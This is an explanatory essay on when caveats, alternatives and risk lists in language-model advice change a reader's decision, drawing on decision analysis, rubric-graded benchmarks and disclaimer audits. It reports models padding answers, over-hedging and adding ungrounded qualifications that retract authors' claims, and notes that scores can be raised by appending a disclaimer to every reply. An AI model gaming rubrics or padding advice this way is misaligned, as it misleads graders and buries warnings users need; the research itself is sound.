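# Caveats, alternatives and risk lists that do not affect a language model's conclusion

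## When does a caveat, an alternative or a risk matter to a decision?

A good way to judge whether a caveat, an alternative or a risk matters to a decision is to ask whether the reader would act differently on learning the truth about it. This test comes from decision analysis, which applies probability theory to practical choices. When people ask language models for advice about health, money, law or business, the answers often include caveats that qualify or limit the recommendation, alternatives to it, and risks that might spoil the plan. Some of this material helps the reader choose or act. The rest does neither, takes time to read and can hide a warning that deserves attention. Wording is a poor guide to which is which, because a caveat can be true, sensible and well phrased without affecting the decision.

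Suppose the owner of a furniture workshop has time for only one of two contracts and asks a model which to sign. The model might answer as follows.

> Sign contract A. It pays more than contract B unless your timber supplier fails, which is unlikely. Keep these risks in mind. The timber supplier could fail. Your rent may go up this spring. Demand for furniture could weaken next year. Delivery is due on 1 June, so confirm that your second saw will be back from repair. The customer pays ninety days after delivery, so set aside cash for wages. Any contract carries some legal risk.

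Three of the six risks (the rent, the demand and the legal risk) could be cut without loss to the owner. The rent is the same under either contract, both contracts fix their price in advance, so next year's demand does not affect them, and the remark about legal risk applies to any contract. The supplier risk matters to the choice because a failure would make B the better contract. The broken saw and the ninety-day wait probably do not change the choice, but the owner needs to make a phone call about the saw and set aside money for the wait.

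A *performative caveat* is a caveat, alternative or risk that changes neither the conclusion nor what the reader should do. A *decision-relevant caveat* could change the recommended action, or it tells the reader what to check or prepare for. A performative caveat may still be true, as all three idle items above are. The same sentence can also be performative in one answer and decision-relevant in another. If the owner had asked whether to buy a third saw, the remark about next year's demand might have been the most useful one in the answer.

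### The value of information

Imagine that someone could tell the reader, before the choice, the truth about the matter that a caveat raises. If no possible answer would change the best action, the matter has no bearing on the choice. If some answer would change it, the gain that the reader can expect from knowing is the *value of information*:

$$\text{value of information} = E\Big[\max_a u(a,s)\Big] - \max_a E\big[u(a,s)\big]$$

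*a* is an action, *s* is the state of the world (the supplier fails, or it does not), and *u* is utility, the worth to the reader of taking action *a* in state *s*. *E* is the probability-weighted average. The first term applies when the reader learns the state before choosing the best action, and the second when the reader must choose one action without knowing the state. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when a single action is best in every state. For a risk-neutral reader, utility can be money. For other readers, as *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains, analysts use either the expected increase in utility or the most that the reader should pay to learn the state.

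For example, Contract A pays 100, or 40 if the supplier fails, which happens with probability 0.1. Contract B pays 80 either way.

| | Supplier delivers (0.9) | Supplier fails (0.1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract A | 100 | 40 | 94 |
| Contract B | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Best contract, chosen with advance knowledge | 100 (A) | 80 (B) | 98 |

Without advance knowledge, the owner should sign A and expect 94. An owner who knew in advance whether the supplier would deliver would sign A nine times in ten and B otherwise, and would expect 98. That knowledge is therefore worth 98 − 94 = 4. A rent rise, by contrast, would take 5 from either payoff. A would still beat B by 20 if the supplier delivered and trail it by 40 if the supplier failed. Learning about the rent would therefore never change which contract the owner signs, and is worth 0 however likely the rise is.

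A risk can be specific to the recommended option and still not matter to the decision. If a supplier failure cut contract A to 85 instead of 40, A would be the better contract whether or not the supplier failed. A warning about the supplier would accurately describe a possible loss of 15, but it would not affect which contract to sign.

The same arithmetic can make a bare warning more useful. Contract A has the higher expected payoff as long as the probability of failure is below one third, since 100 − 60 × ⅓ = 80. The model could therefore replace "The supplier could fail", which doesn't help the owner choose, with "Choose B if you think the chance of failure is above one in three". An owner who has heard rumours about the supplier could then act on them.

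Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer and one of the founders of decision analysis, worked through a less obvious case in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He began by objecting that information theory, as engineers then used it, measured information by probability alone, although a decision maker also needs to know what is at stake. By that measure, losing one's fortune and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally likely.

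In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. If the company bids below the rival, it wins and earns its bid minus its cost. With no further information, its best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would raise the expected profit to 28/96, a gain of 1/96. Learning the rival's bid instead would raise it to 54/96, a gain of 27/96. The rival's bid has only twice the range of the company's cost, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much, because the company can then bid just under it or stay out if the price is too low. If the company knows only its own cost, it can do little more than adjust its bid slightly.

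The size of an uncertainty is a weak guide to how much it matters to the choice, so a model that names the largest unknowns may not have named the useful ones. Uncertainties can also matter in combination. Howard found that knowing both quantities was worth 29/96, slightly more than the 28/96 total for knowing each one separately. Two facts may therefore be worth little separately but more together, and an editor who tests caveats by deleting them one at a time can miss this.

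Howard also pointed out that no real investigation is worth more than perfect knowledge would be. In the example with the two contracts, a credit check that exposed half of all failing suppliers and never raised a false alarm would be worth 2, so the owner should not pay 3 for it. The same limit applies to advice to "do further research".

### What the test leaves out

The calculation depends on which actions are available. Knowing about the loss of 5 was worth 0 to the choice between the contracts, but it can be worth something once the owner is able to prepare for the loss. Suppose the loss has a probability of 0.2 and a precaution costing 2 would prevent it. An owner who doesn't know whether the loss is coming would do better to skip the precaution, because it costs 2 to avoid an expected loss of 1. An owner who knew in advance would pay the 2 only when the loss was coming, at an expected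 cost of 0.4 instead of 1, and would be better off by 0.6. The definition of a decision-relevant caveat therefore includes checking and preparing as well as choosing.

Consent is a harder case, because a patient who is certain to accept an operation may still be entitled to hear that it carries a risk of death. Howard and Matheson include Howard's 1980 essay on risks to life, which rests on the principle that no one may impose a large risk on another person without that person's consent. The essay reserves the weighing of such risks for the individual or an agent the individual has appointed. Howard imagines a pill that comes with a payment and has a small probability of killing painlessly. Whether to swallow it depends on how the person trades consumption against length of life, so two people with the same facts may rightly differ. The essay is about imposed hazards, but its reasoning also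 applies to advice. The *u* in the formula is the reader's, and a model seldom has good information about it. A model that omits a risk because most people would accept it is therefore making a decision that belongs to the reader.

This reason for disclosure has limits. To consent to a risk, a reader must be able to recognise it and, if possible, have some idea of its size. "One patient in fifty loses some hearing" provides both, whereas "any procedure carries risk" doesn't identify a particular risk to agree to. The formula also leaves out the attention that every sentence takes. A caveat with a tiny positive value can take more attention than it justifies, especially when the reader must get through it to reach a more important one.

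### Why graders ask for alternatives and risks

People who grade advice have good reason to look for alternatives and risks in it. They can rarely wait for the outcome, which would often mislead them anyway because luck can make a sound decision end badly or a reckless one turn out well.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, measured how strongly outcomes sway people who already have all the relevant facts. In their first experiment, 20 students read short accounts of medical decisions and rated the thinking behind each one from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one account, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years of life expectancy but kills 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, though the odds were identical.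 Across all the matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70. The sample was small, but a preregistered replication with 692 participants, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), again found the bias.

Decision analysts therefore judge the process by which a decision is made. *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) lists six requirements that an evaluator can examine before anyone acts: an appropriate frame (solving the right problem), creative alternatives, relevant and reliable information, clear values and trade-offs, sound reasoning, and commitment to action. *Requirements of Decision Quality* (2016), a chart from the consulting firm Strategic Decisions Group, compares the six to links in a chain, so a decision is no better than its weakest link.

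On this view a request for alternatives and risks is entirely reasonable. A recommendation that considered one option has a weak link, and an evaluator would like to know. The trouble is that the six requirements differ in how easily a writer can imitate them. To frame a problem well one has to understand it. A list of alternatives and risks takes only general knowledge of the subject, and it looks much the same whether the writer weighed the items or added them after the choice was made. (Whether the considerations that a model lists affect its conclusion is an empirical question, which researchers test by altering the model's stated reasoning.)

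People also give credit for steps that could not have changed anything. In three of Baron and Hershey's accounts, a physician orders a test for a foot infection. The test is so inaccurate that the best course is to treat the patient whatever the result, so its value of information is zero. The students rated the decision to order it between 1.15 and 1.40 on average, the three highest averages in the experiment and above every decision to operate. There were only 20 students, and their ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of about 1.8. Still, the result suggests that human graders can approve of a step that looks diligent even when no language model is involved.

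### Judges, rubrics and rewards

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so developers now leave much of the grading to an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or compares models' answers. The judge often works from a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria usually written for a single prompt. Researchers call a judge that checks these criteria one by one a *verifier*.

Rubrics written by professionals explicitly reward caveats. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in finance and law, with 19,356 criteria. One category of criteria, on handling uncertainty, covers stating assumptions, asking clarifying questions and presenting alternative scenarios. Another covers financial and regulatory risks, and the legal rubrics also have one for flagging limitations and including disclaimers "where necessary". Independent specialists who reviewed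 the criteria endorsed 93.9 per cent of them. Criteria can also carry negative weights, for instance to penalise an answer that discusses a section of the tax code irrelevant to the question.

Akyürek and colleagues also compared judges with experts on 101 tasks. Two of the three judges agreed with the experts about as much as the experts agreed with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.60 compared with 0.59 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). A capable judge can apparently tell whether an answer meets a criterion about as well as an expert can, but this doesn't show whether the criterion captures anything the reader needs.

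Much depends on how the criteria are worded. In *KWBench*, a benchmark of 223 professional tasks, Maloo (2026) gives rubric writers the rule "Test action, not acknowledgment". Under that rule, a criterion should require a way of reducing a risk, not just a mention of it. In a task about announcing layoffs, an early draft of the rubric gave credit for suggesting honest communication, which an answer could do by restating the assignment. The revised criteria require an explanation of why staff would not believe a promise of "no further cuts" during the second layoff in eighteen months. Maloo found that answers that missed a task's central problem still met roughly half of the non-mandatory criteria.

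To turn the judge's verdicts into a single number, developers commonly use a weighted sum. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *w* the weight of a criterion, and *c* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. They set the weight at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. Apply those weights to the workshop:

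- the answer recommends contract A (essential, 1.0);
- it names the supplier's failure as a risk (important, 0.7);
- it mentions a further alternative (optional, 0.3).

An answer that meets the first two criteria scores 1.7/2.0 = 0.85. Adding "You could also look for a third customer" raises the score to 1.0, even if the owner has no prospect of finding one. An answer that recommends contract B but contains both of the other items scores 0.5, because in a sum other items can make up for a failed one, whereas in a chain one failed link would have made the whole answer fail. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the entire rubric and asking for a single mark, which gave the strongest results overall.

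In *rubric-based reinforcement learning* the score becomes a training signal. The model in training, which researchers call the *policy*, writes several answers to each prompt (sixteen in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues). A judge grades them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers resembling the high scorers become more likely. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual objective as

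$$\max_\theta\; E\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy $\pi_\theta$. The second is a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from a reference model. Neither term depends on whether a sentence changed the conclusion or helped the reader, unless a criterion tests for it.

Many experiments on this subject use HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. It consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric. Physicians wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria in total, according to a comparison of benchmarks by Akyürek and colleagues. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the largest possible positive total. A single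 conversation can therefore score below zero. The overall result is the average across conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1 (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026).

One of HealthBench's seven themes is hedging, or responding under uncertainty. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) show how answers are scored in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, using examples from their own medical assistant. In one conversation, a user demanded a final answer on the cause of a headache and refused to give more information. The assistant earned 5 points for saying it could not make a diagnosis and 5 for recommending a healthcare professional. In another, a clinician described a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure kept falling after treatment for a joint bleed. The assistant earned 7 points for mentioning fluid resuscitation, but it did not say to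 call for emergency help, so it missed 10 points and lost another 10, ending at −3 out of a possible 25.

The missing instruction in the second case was the content most relevant to the user's decision that the answer could have included. The referral for the headache is harder to classify. It gives the user something to do, but it would fit nearly any headache because it doesn't name the symptoms that would make a visit urgent. Rubric points reward both kinds of sentence, and because HealthBench mostly rewards the presence of content, a model loses more by omitting content than by including too much. *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on a medical model, found that omitted points outnumbered penalties among its base model's failures.

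HealthBench is still in use, and some developers now correct its scores for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies a correction that, on the hardest subset, subtracts about 8 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. KMed-31B's answers on that subset averaged about 4,100 characters, so the correction lowered its score by roughly 16 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,700 characters, and its score rose slightly.

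## How often do models add disclaimers and referrals to their advice?

Language models recommend a professional in most of their answers to mental-health questions, but they rarely state that they are not qualified to advise. A *referral* sends the reader to someone else, such as a doctor or a crisis line. A *disclaimer* is about the model itself, such as "I am an AI, not a doctor". Published rates range from about 1 per cent to 85 per cent, largely because some studies count only referrals and others count only disclaimers.

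### An audit of mental-health advice

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, wrote 19 short case descriptions. Seventeen concern conditions such as depression or anorexia. The other two, a recent bereavement and a period of everyday stress, are controls in which treatment was probably unnecessary. Each case comes in three versions: a clinician's notes on a patient, a caregiver's account of a loved one, and a first-person account. The researchers followed each version with an open question ("What would you recommend for this patient?") or a yes/no question about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. They sent every combination three times to each of 41 models from eight developers and collected 35,055 answers. An LLM judge marked whether each answer advised consulting a professional and whether it contained a disclaimer.

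| Answers | Recommend a professional | Contain a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.4% | 11.2% |
| To clinicians | 65.9% | 5.5% |
| To caregivers | 95.3% | 14.3% |
| To patients | 95.1% | 13.8% |
| From GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| From Claude Opus 4.5 | 63.5% | 0.6% |
| From Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.6% | 47.0% |
| From Qwen 3.5 Plus | 98.0% | 91.0% |

Models that often refer readers to a professional do not necessarily add disclaimers often. Twenty-one of the models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers, so a few models with very high rates account for much of the 11 per cent. Models also differed in how much they adjusted their referrals to the reader. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended a professional in 18 per cent of its answers to clinicians and 86 per cent of its answers to patients, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 93 per cent and 94 per cent respectively.

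The disclaimer figures are more reliable than the referral figures. On a test sample of 200 answers, pairs of human coders agreed about disclaimers 93 per cent of the time but about referrals only 77 per cent of the time. The coders found referrals in 74 per cent of the sample and the judge in 85 per cent, so the true referral rate may be noticeably lower than the reported rate. Flathers and colleagues queried the models without the instructions that developers add in their consumer products.

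### Which referrals could help the reader?

Referrals often matter to the decisions of patients who ask about medication, because they need a prescriber to get it. Of the answers to these patients, 99.6 per cent recommended a professional. The clinician's version of the prompt named the diagnosis in all 17 non-control cases, while the patient's version named it in seven and described symptoms in the rest. This gave patients more reason to see someone, so part of the gap between 95 and 66 per cent may come from the missing diagnosis rather than from who was asking.

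Some of the referrals behind the 66 per cent for clinicians are sound, even though the person asking is already a professional. In one answer about a patient with binge-eating disorder, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended prompt referral to an eating-disorder clinician or programme because the patient was bingeing four or five times a week. It added that more intensive care was an option if ordinary outpatient treatment was not enough. A family doctor could act on that, but a specialist in eating disorders would learn little from it. The model cannot tell which of them is asking when the prompt is written like a line from a medical chart.

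Other referrals don't require anyone to do anything new. The human coders' guide defined referrals to include professionals already involved in the patient's care, as in "your prescriber will monitor." A psychiatrist who has just prescribed a drug gains nothing from that sentence.

Performative referrals are most likely in the answers about everyday stress. The researchers also had 29 of the models rate treatments, and for this case the models ranked "no intervention" first or joint first in 93 per cent of the ratings. Yet 64 per cent of the answers recommended seeing a professional. A referral can help even when treatment is unnecessary, if it says when to seek help. For the bereavement case, GPT-5-mini advised the reader to seek help if they were using alcohol or drugs to cope or had thoughts of harming themselves.

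Many of the caveats that models attached to risky treatments were also correct and important, because a reader who ignored them could choose the wrong treatment. Of 541 answers about generalised anxiety that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that can cause dependence, 539 warned about dependence, set a time limit or said the drug was not a first choice. Deep brain stimulation, which requires surgery, came up in 408 answers about obsessive-compulsive disorder, and 382 of them reserved it for illness that had not responded to other treatments. These counts come from searching for keywords near each mention of the treatment, so they don't measure how well the models explained the caveats.

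A referral can also take the place of information. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug approved in the United States for binge-eating disorder. In reply to the open question, models recommended it in 92 per cent of answers to clinicians but only 18 per cent of answers to patients. When patients asked about medication, models recommended it in 79 per cent of answers, so they did have the information. A patient told only to see a professional may not know there is a drug to ask about.

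### Disclaimers since 2022

Disclaimers in the narrow sense appear to have been more common in earlier models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, based on common internet searches, to 17 models released between 2022 and 2025. They asked each question three times. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or that its answer could not replace professional advice. Suggestions to consult a doctor did not count, so their results are comparable to the audit's 11 per cent, not its 85 per cent. The average rate fell from 26.3 per cent for models from 2022 to 12.4 per cent for 2023, 7.5 per cent for 2024 and 0.97 per cent for 2025.

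The decline is steep, but it is measured from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose rate depended heavily on the subject. It added disclaimers to 80.7 per cent of its answers on mental health and 0.3 per cent of those on medication safety. The audit also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, using only mental health questions, and found disclaimers in just 13 per cent of its answers. The developer may have changed the model between the two studies, but the way researchers phrase questions and count disclaimers can probably affect the rate as much as several years of new models. The rise from 0.97 per cent in one study to 11 per cent in the next is therefore not good evidence that disclaimers have returned.

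Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 27 per cent of mammograms, 69 per cent of chest X-rays and 26 per cent of skin images. The other three models from 2025 were at or near zero, so the average across all four should be about 10 per cent.

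The researchers consider the decline dangerous because readers may mistake a fluent answer for expert guidance. They want a disclaimer in every medical answer, but they counted disclaimers without testing readers, so they are assuming that "I am not a doctor" would make people more careful. They also propose adapting disclaimers to the seriousness of the case, which is easier to defend. Models already did this to some extent with images, adding disclaimers more often for high-risk findings. In answers to written questions, however, disclaimers were less common for emergencies (4.8 per cent) than for questions about managing symptoms (14.1 per cent).

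### Disclaimers in conversations about suicide

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) found disclaimers to be about as rare in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The benchmark has 718 simulated conversations, with user messages written by clinicians. Each conversation has its own rubric, and a panel of three LLM judges decides which criteria a model's final reply meets. The criteria fall into seven groups. Across 25 models, the median share of criteria met was 8.3 per cent for disclaimers, the lowest of the seven groups, compared with 46.0 per cent for calming the situation, 70.3 per cent for crisis resources and 98.2 per cent for avoiding moralising. One model reached 84.6 per cent on disclaimers, so the others are probably able to add them too.

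The low score is weaker evidence of a clinical failing than it appears, because the disclaimer criteria came from a fixed list in a prompt rather than from clinicians' judgements about each conversation. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, drafted the rubrics from the clinicians' notes, and its prompt listed the seven dimensions. All 659 drafts that the researchers kept had exactly one criterion for each dimension, so every draft included a disclaimer criterion regardless of the conversation. The clinicians then revised the drafts and could delete anything that did not apply. They evidently saw some use for the disclaimer criterion, since 669 of the 718 final rubrics still have one, but they cut this dimension's share of the weight more than any other's, to about 5 per cent of the total.

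When Rein and colleagues dropped the disclaimer criteria and rescaled the remaining weights, the models' scores rose by 0.002 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their order stayed the same. The dropped criteria carried 5 per cent of the weight, which limited how much a score could rise. Qwen3.8 Max rose from 0.776 to 0.815, close to the 0.817 (0.776/0.95) it would have reached if it had met none of the disclaimer criteria. Muse Spark 1.2, the leading model, gained only 0.002 because it already met most of them.

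By the same arithmetic, a developer could raise a typical model's score by 0.04 to 0.05 by adding a suitable one-sentence disclaimer to every final reply. That is more than the 0.024 gap between the best and worst of seven models near the middle of the ranking.

Referrals were far more common than disclaimers here too, but they were often too general. Models missed at least one criterion on resources in 35.3 per cent of the conversations in which they recognised the crisis. The researchers examined 200 of the conversations with a missed criterion and found that the model still directed the user towards human help at some point in 94.5 per cent of them. The model usually fell short by making a generic or incomplete suggestion where the clinician had asked for a particular service or safety step.

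### Do models express too little uncertainty?

Models can also hedge too little, sounding surer than the evidence allows. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) summarises two earlier findings. Ulmer and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers favoured helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, and so contained few hedging words. Harsha and colleagues (2023) found that models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94 per cent, regardless of the explanations' quality.

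Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' own experiment had mixed results. They gave nine models sets of probability estimates, presented as forecasts of events such as floods or cancer. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. All nine models overstated likelihood on average, compared with the probabilities that experts attach to the likelihood phrases, although the error was tiny for the strongest model, GPT-5.4. Overstating the chance of a cure shows too little caution because it gives false hope, but overstating the chance of a flood gives an excessive warning.

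The models mostly described the forecast's certainty with middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whether the estimates were tightly grouped or more spread out. Stating the relevant statistics in the prompt did not improve their choices. Readers have no reason to act differently on firm and shaky forecasts when both carry the same hedge.

But the test was somewhat harsh, because its scoring penalised models for leaving phrases unused even though all the forecasts were fairly precise. For a forecast near 45 per cent, the standard deviation of the estimates ranged only from 1.6 to about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would have described none of them well. Choosing from a fixed list also differs from writing advice freely, where a model can leave out uncertainty altogether.

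### Verbosity compensation

An older line of work connects padding with a model's own uncertainty. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, coined the term *verbosity compensation* for answers that could be shorter without losing information, given by a model that has been told to be concise. They chose questions with correct answers of at most three words and asked 14 models to reply with a single phrase if possible. They counted any answer of more than three tokens (words or parts of words) as verbose. After reading a selection of verbose answers that were not fully correct, they distinguished five types:

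- ambiguity, such as "It is very large" in reply to a question about the size of a dataset;
- repetition of the question;
- enumeration, such as "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the correct answer was a bunny costume;
- unnecessary detail;
- unnecessary formatting.

Enumeration is the closest of these to the lists of alternatives that models add to advice, because it covers several possibilities without committing to one. Overall, an average of 29 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were verbose, rising to 50 per cent on the worst of the five sets of questions. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average, at 14 per cent.

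The researchers then compared answer length with uncertainty. For open models they used perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words it produces. For a closed model they sampled several answers to the same question and measured how much they differed. Uncertainty rose with length in all four models. Verbose answers also contained, on average, 12 percentage points less of the correct answer.

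Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unsure model starts with a safe but uninformative word and then has to finish the phrase. Alternatively, difficult questions could cause both the uncertainty and the length. The models date from 2024 and their answers were only a few words long, so the rates don't show how often current models pad their advice. If the link between uncertainty and length holds for longer answers, some lists of alternatives are a sign of doubt.

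### What can a count show?

Counts are useful for comparing models, readers and kinds of caveat, and for checking whether models adjust their caveats to the case. In the audit, the share of answers to the open question that recommended a professional ranged from 53 per cent for everyday stress to 97 per cent for obsessive-compulsive disorder. But Qwen 3.5 Plus added disclaimers to at least 87 per cent of its answers whether the reader was a clinician, a caregiver or a patient, which looks more like a habit.

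Even so, a caveat that a model always includes may be useful in each case, such as a crisis line number for people considering suicide, and one that varies with the severity of the case may still repeat what the reader already knows. None of these studies measured what readers would have done without the caveats.

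## What do models add when a text must withstand review?

When a user asks OpenAI's recent models to make a scientific paragraph withstand peer review, the models add caveats that the original authors did not write. Human annotators checked a sample of these caveats and found that most gave a careful reader no new information. The main evidence is *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compared each model's text with an original written by people. The annotators read the full papers before deciding whether a caveat was needed.

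Liao and colleagues use the term *defensive writing* for changes that narrow or question the authors' claims without support in the material the model had. They tested two explanations. The model may be correcting overstated claims, or it may be writing for an expected critic.

### How the study measured added caveats

The researchers took 77 paragraphs from 20 peer-reviewed computer science papers that were online before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their authors had no conversational assistant. Twenty paragraphs distinguish the paper's work from earlier research, 20 state its contributions, 20 analyse results, and 17 discuss what the results mean. The paragraphs average 128 words.

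The researchers tested twelve models, eight from OpenAI (from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra) and four from other developers. In the rewriting task, a model was given one paragraph and a short description of where in the paper it came from. The researchers told it that the paper was going to a leading conference and asked for a revision that "holds up under peer review". In the other task, the model wrote paragraphs from an evidence sheet that listed the paper's methods and results, including the unfavourable ones, but not the authors' interpretations.

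A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then labelled every sentence in the originals and the models' texts without knowing who had written them. It compared each sentence with the source the writer had, which was either the original paragraph or the evidence sheet. Three kinds of sentence count as an *ungrounded qualification*:

- a statement of what the results do not show, or of how readers should not interpret them;
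- a doubt, such as a possible confounding factor, that the source does not raise;
- a vague limit on scope, such as "in the evaluated settings", that names no setting.

A limitation that appears in the source does not normally count. The main measure is the rate per 100 words:

$$R_U = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of ungrounded qualifications}}{\text{number of words}}$$

To test the labelling, the researchers had another model write sentences of known types, then planted them in the original paragraphs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash recognised 97 per cent of the planted qualifications and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the planted claims and genuine limitations.

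DeepSeek-V4-Flash also listed the 482 claims in the original paragraphs and recorded what each rewrite did to them. A claim is *softened* if the rewrite makes it more tentative or confines it to the tested settings. It is *retracted* if the rewrite describes it as false, unproven or true only in a narrower form.

One sentence can count under both measures. In a paper about ACML, a method for reducing the messages that software agents send one another, the authors wrote, "The results imply that ACML is a general model". GPT-6 Astra replaced this with a sentence that begins "Although these findings do not establish general applicability" and then calls for more tests. The new sentence is an ungrounded qualification, and it also retracts the authors' claim.

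An ungrounded qualification may still be correct, because the model saw only one paragraph and the rest of the paper could support the doubt. It is therefore not necessarily a performative caveat. The rate measures how much caution the model added, but judging whether that caution was useful requires reading the full paper.

### Which models add them?

The table gives the results for the rewriting task. The first three columns show ungrounded qualifications per 100 words.

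| Writer | Result analysis | Discussion | All paragraphs | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 1.32 | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
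| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

In paragraphs that analyse results, a rate of 0.04 is about one sentence across all 20 originals. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 1.30 is one every 77 words, and almost every such paragraph it rewrote had at least one. Most of its additions were statements of what the results do not show. Across all paragraphs, these made up 0.66 of its overall rate of 0.94. Vague limits on scope, which can be fair descriptions of what the authors tested, made up 0.13.

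The effect is nearly absent in Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the older GPT models. Grok 4.7 added about as many qualifications to discussion paragraphs as GPT-5.6 Sol did, but few elsewhere. A difference of 0.1 at the low end of the table comes from only a few sentences, so the order of those models means little.

GPT-5.1 and later versions used high reasoning effort, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 ran without extended thinking on this task. Reasoning effort alone is unlikely to explain the rise, because GPT-5.1 had the same setting as GPT-6 Astra but a rate of only 0.07.

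GPT-6 Astra also added the most when it wrote from the evidence sheet, scoring 0.52 in result analysis and 0.98 in discussion, where no other model exceeded 0.22. The sheet contained no interpretations, so the model could not have been softening an author's overstatement. The authors' own discussion paragraphs scored 0.38, but the comparison is unfair to them because they knew of limitations that the sheet left out.

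### Polish, accuracy and criticism

The wording of the request made a large difference. Liao and colleagues gave five GPT models and Claude Opus 5.5 the same paragraphs with different instructions, and told them not to add results, numbers or citations. GPT-6 Astra treated the claims in those paragraphs as follows.

| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
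| Polish it for an internal report | 7% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for a conference submission | 11% | 0.0% |
| Maximise the paper's chances of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| The same, with a warning that reviewers are harsh | 33% | 5.8% |
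| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |

When polishing, no model raised the level of ungrounded qualifications above that of the originals. In a separate test with all 12 models, GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 0.94 to 0.03 when the researchers asked only for polishing. A model can therefore add caveats to a paragraph under one request and leave them out of the same paragraph under another.

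Asking for scientific accuracy produced most of the qualifications that asking for a text to withstand peer review did. GPT-6 Astra added 0.61 per 100 words for accuracy, compared with 0.77 when the researchers repeated the peer-review request at the same time. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had much lower rates, but they also added about as many for accuracy as for review. Asking for claims as strong as the evidence warrants reduced GPT-6 Astra's rate to 0.39, still far above its rate when asked to polish the text.

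Naming a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect, and even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 then added qualifications. Asking the models to maximise the chances of acceptance had a much weaker effect, although the stakes are the same, so they seem to respond more to expected criticism than to the prospect of acceptance.

These results only partly support the idea that the model writes for an expected critic. The request for accuracy led to defensive writing without mentioning review, but it did mention that the paper was going to a leading conference, and a model could infer a reviewer from that. The submission alone did not cause the defensive writing, since a request to polish the paper for the same conference added none, but it may have done so in combination with the request to check the claims.

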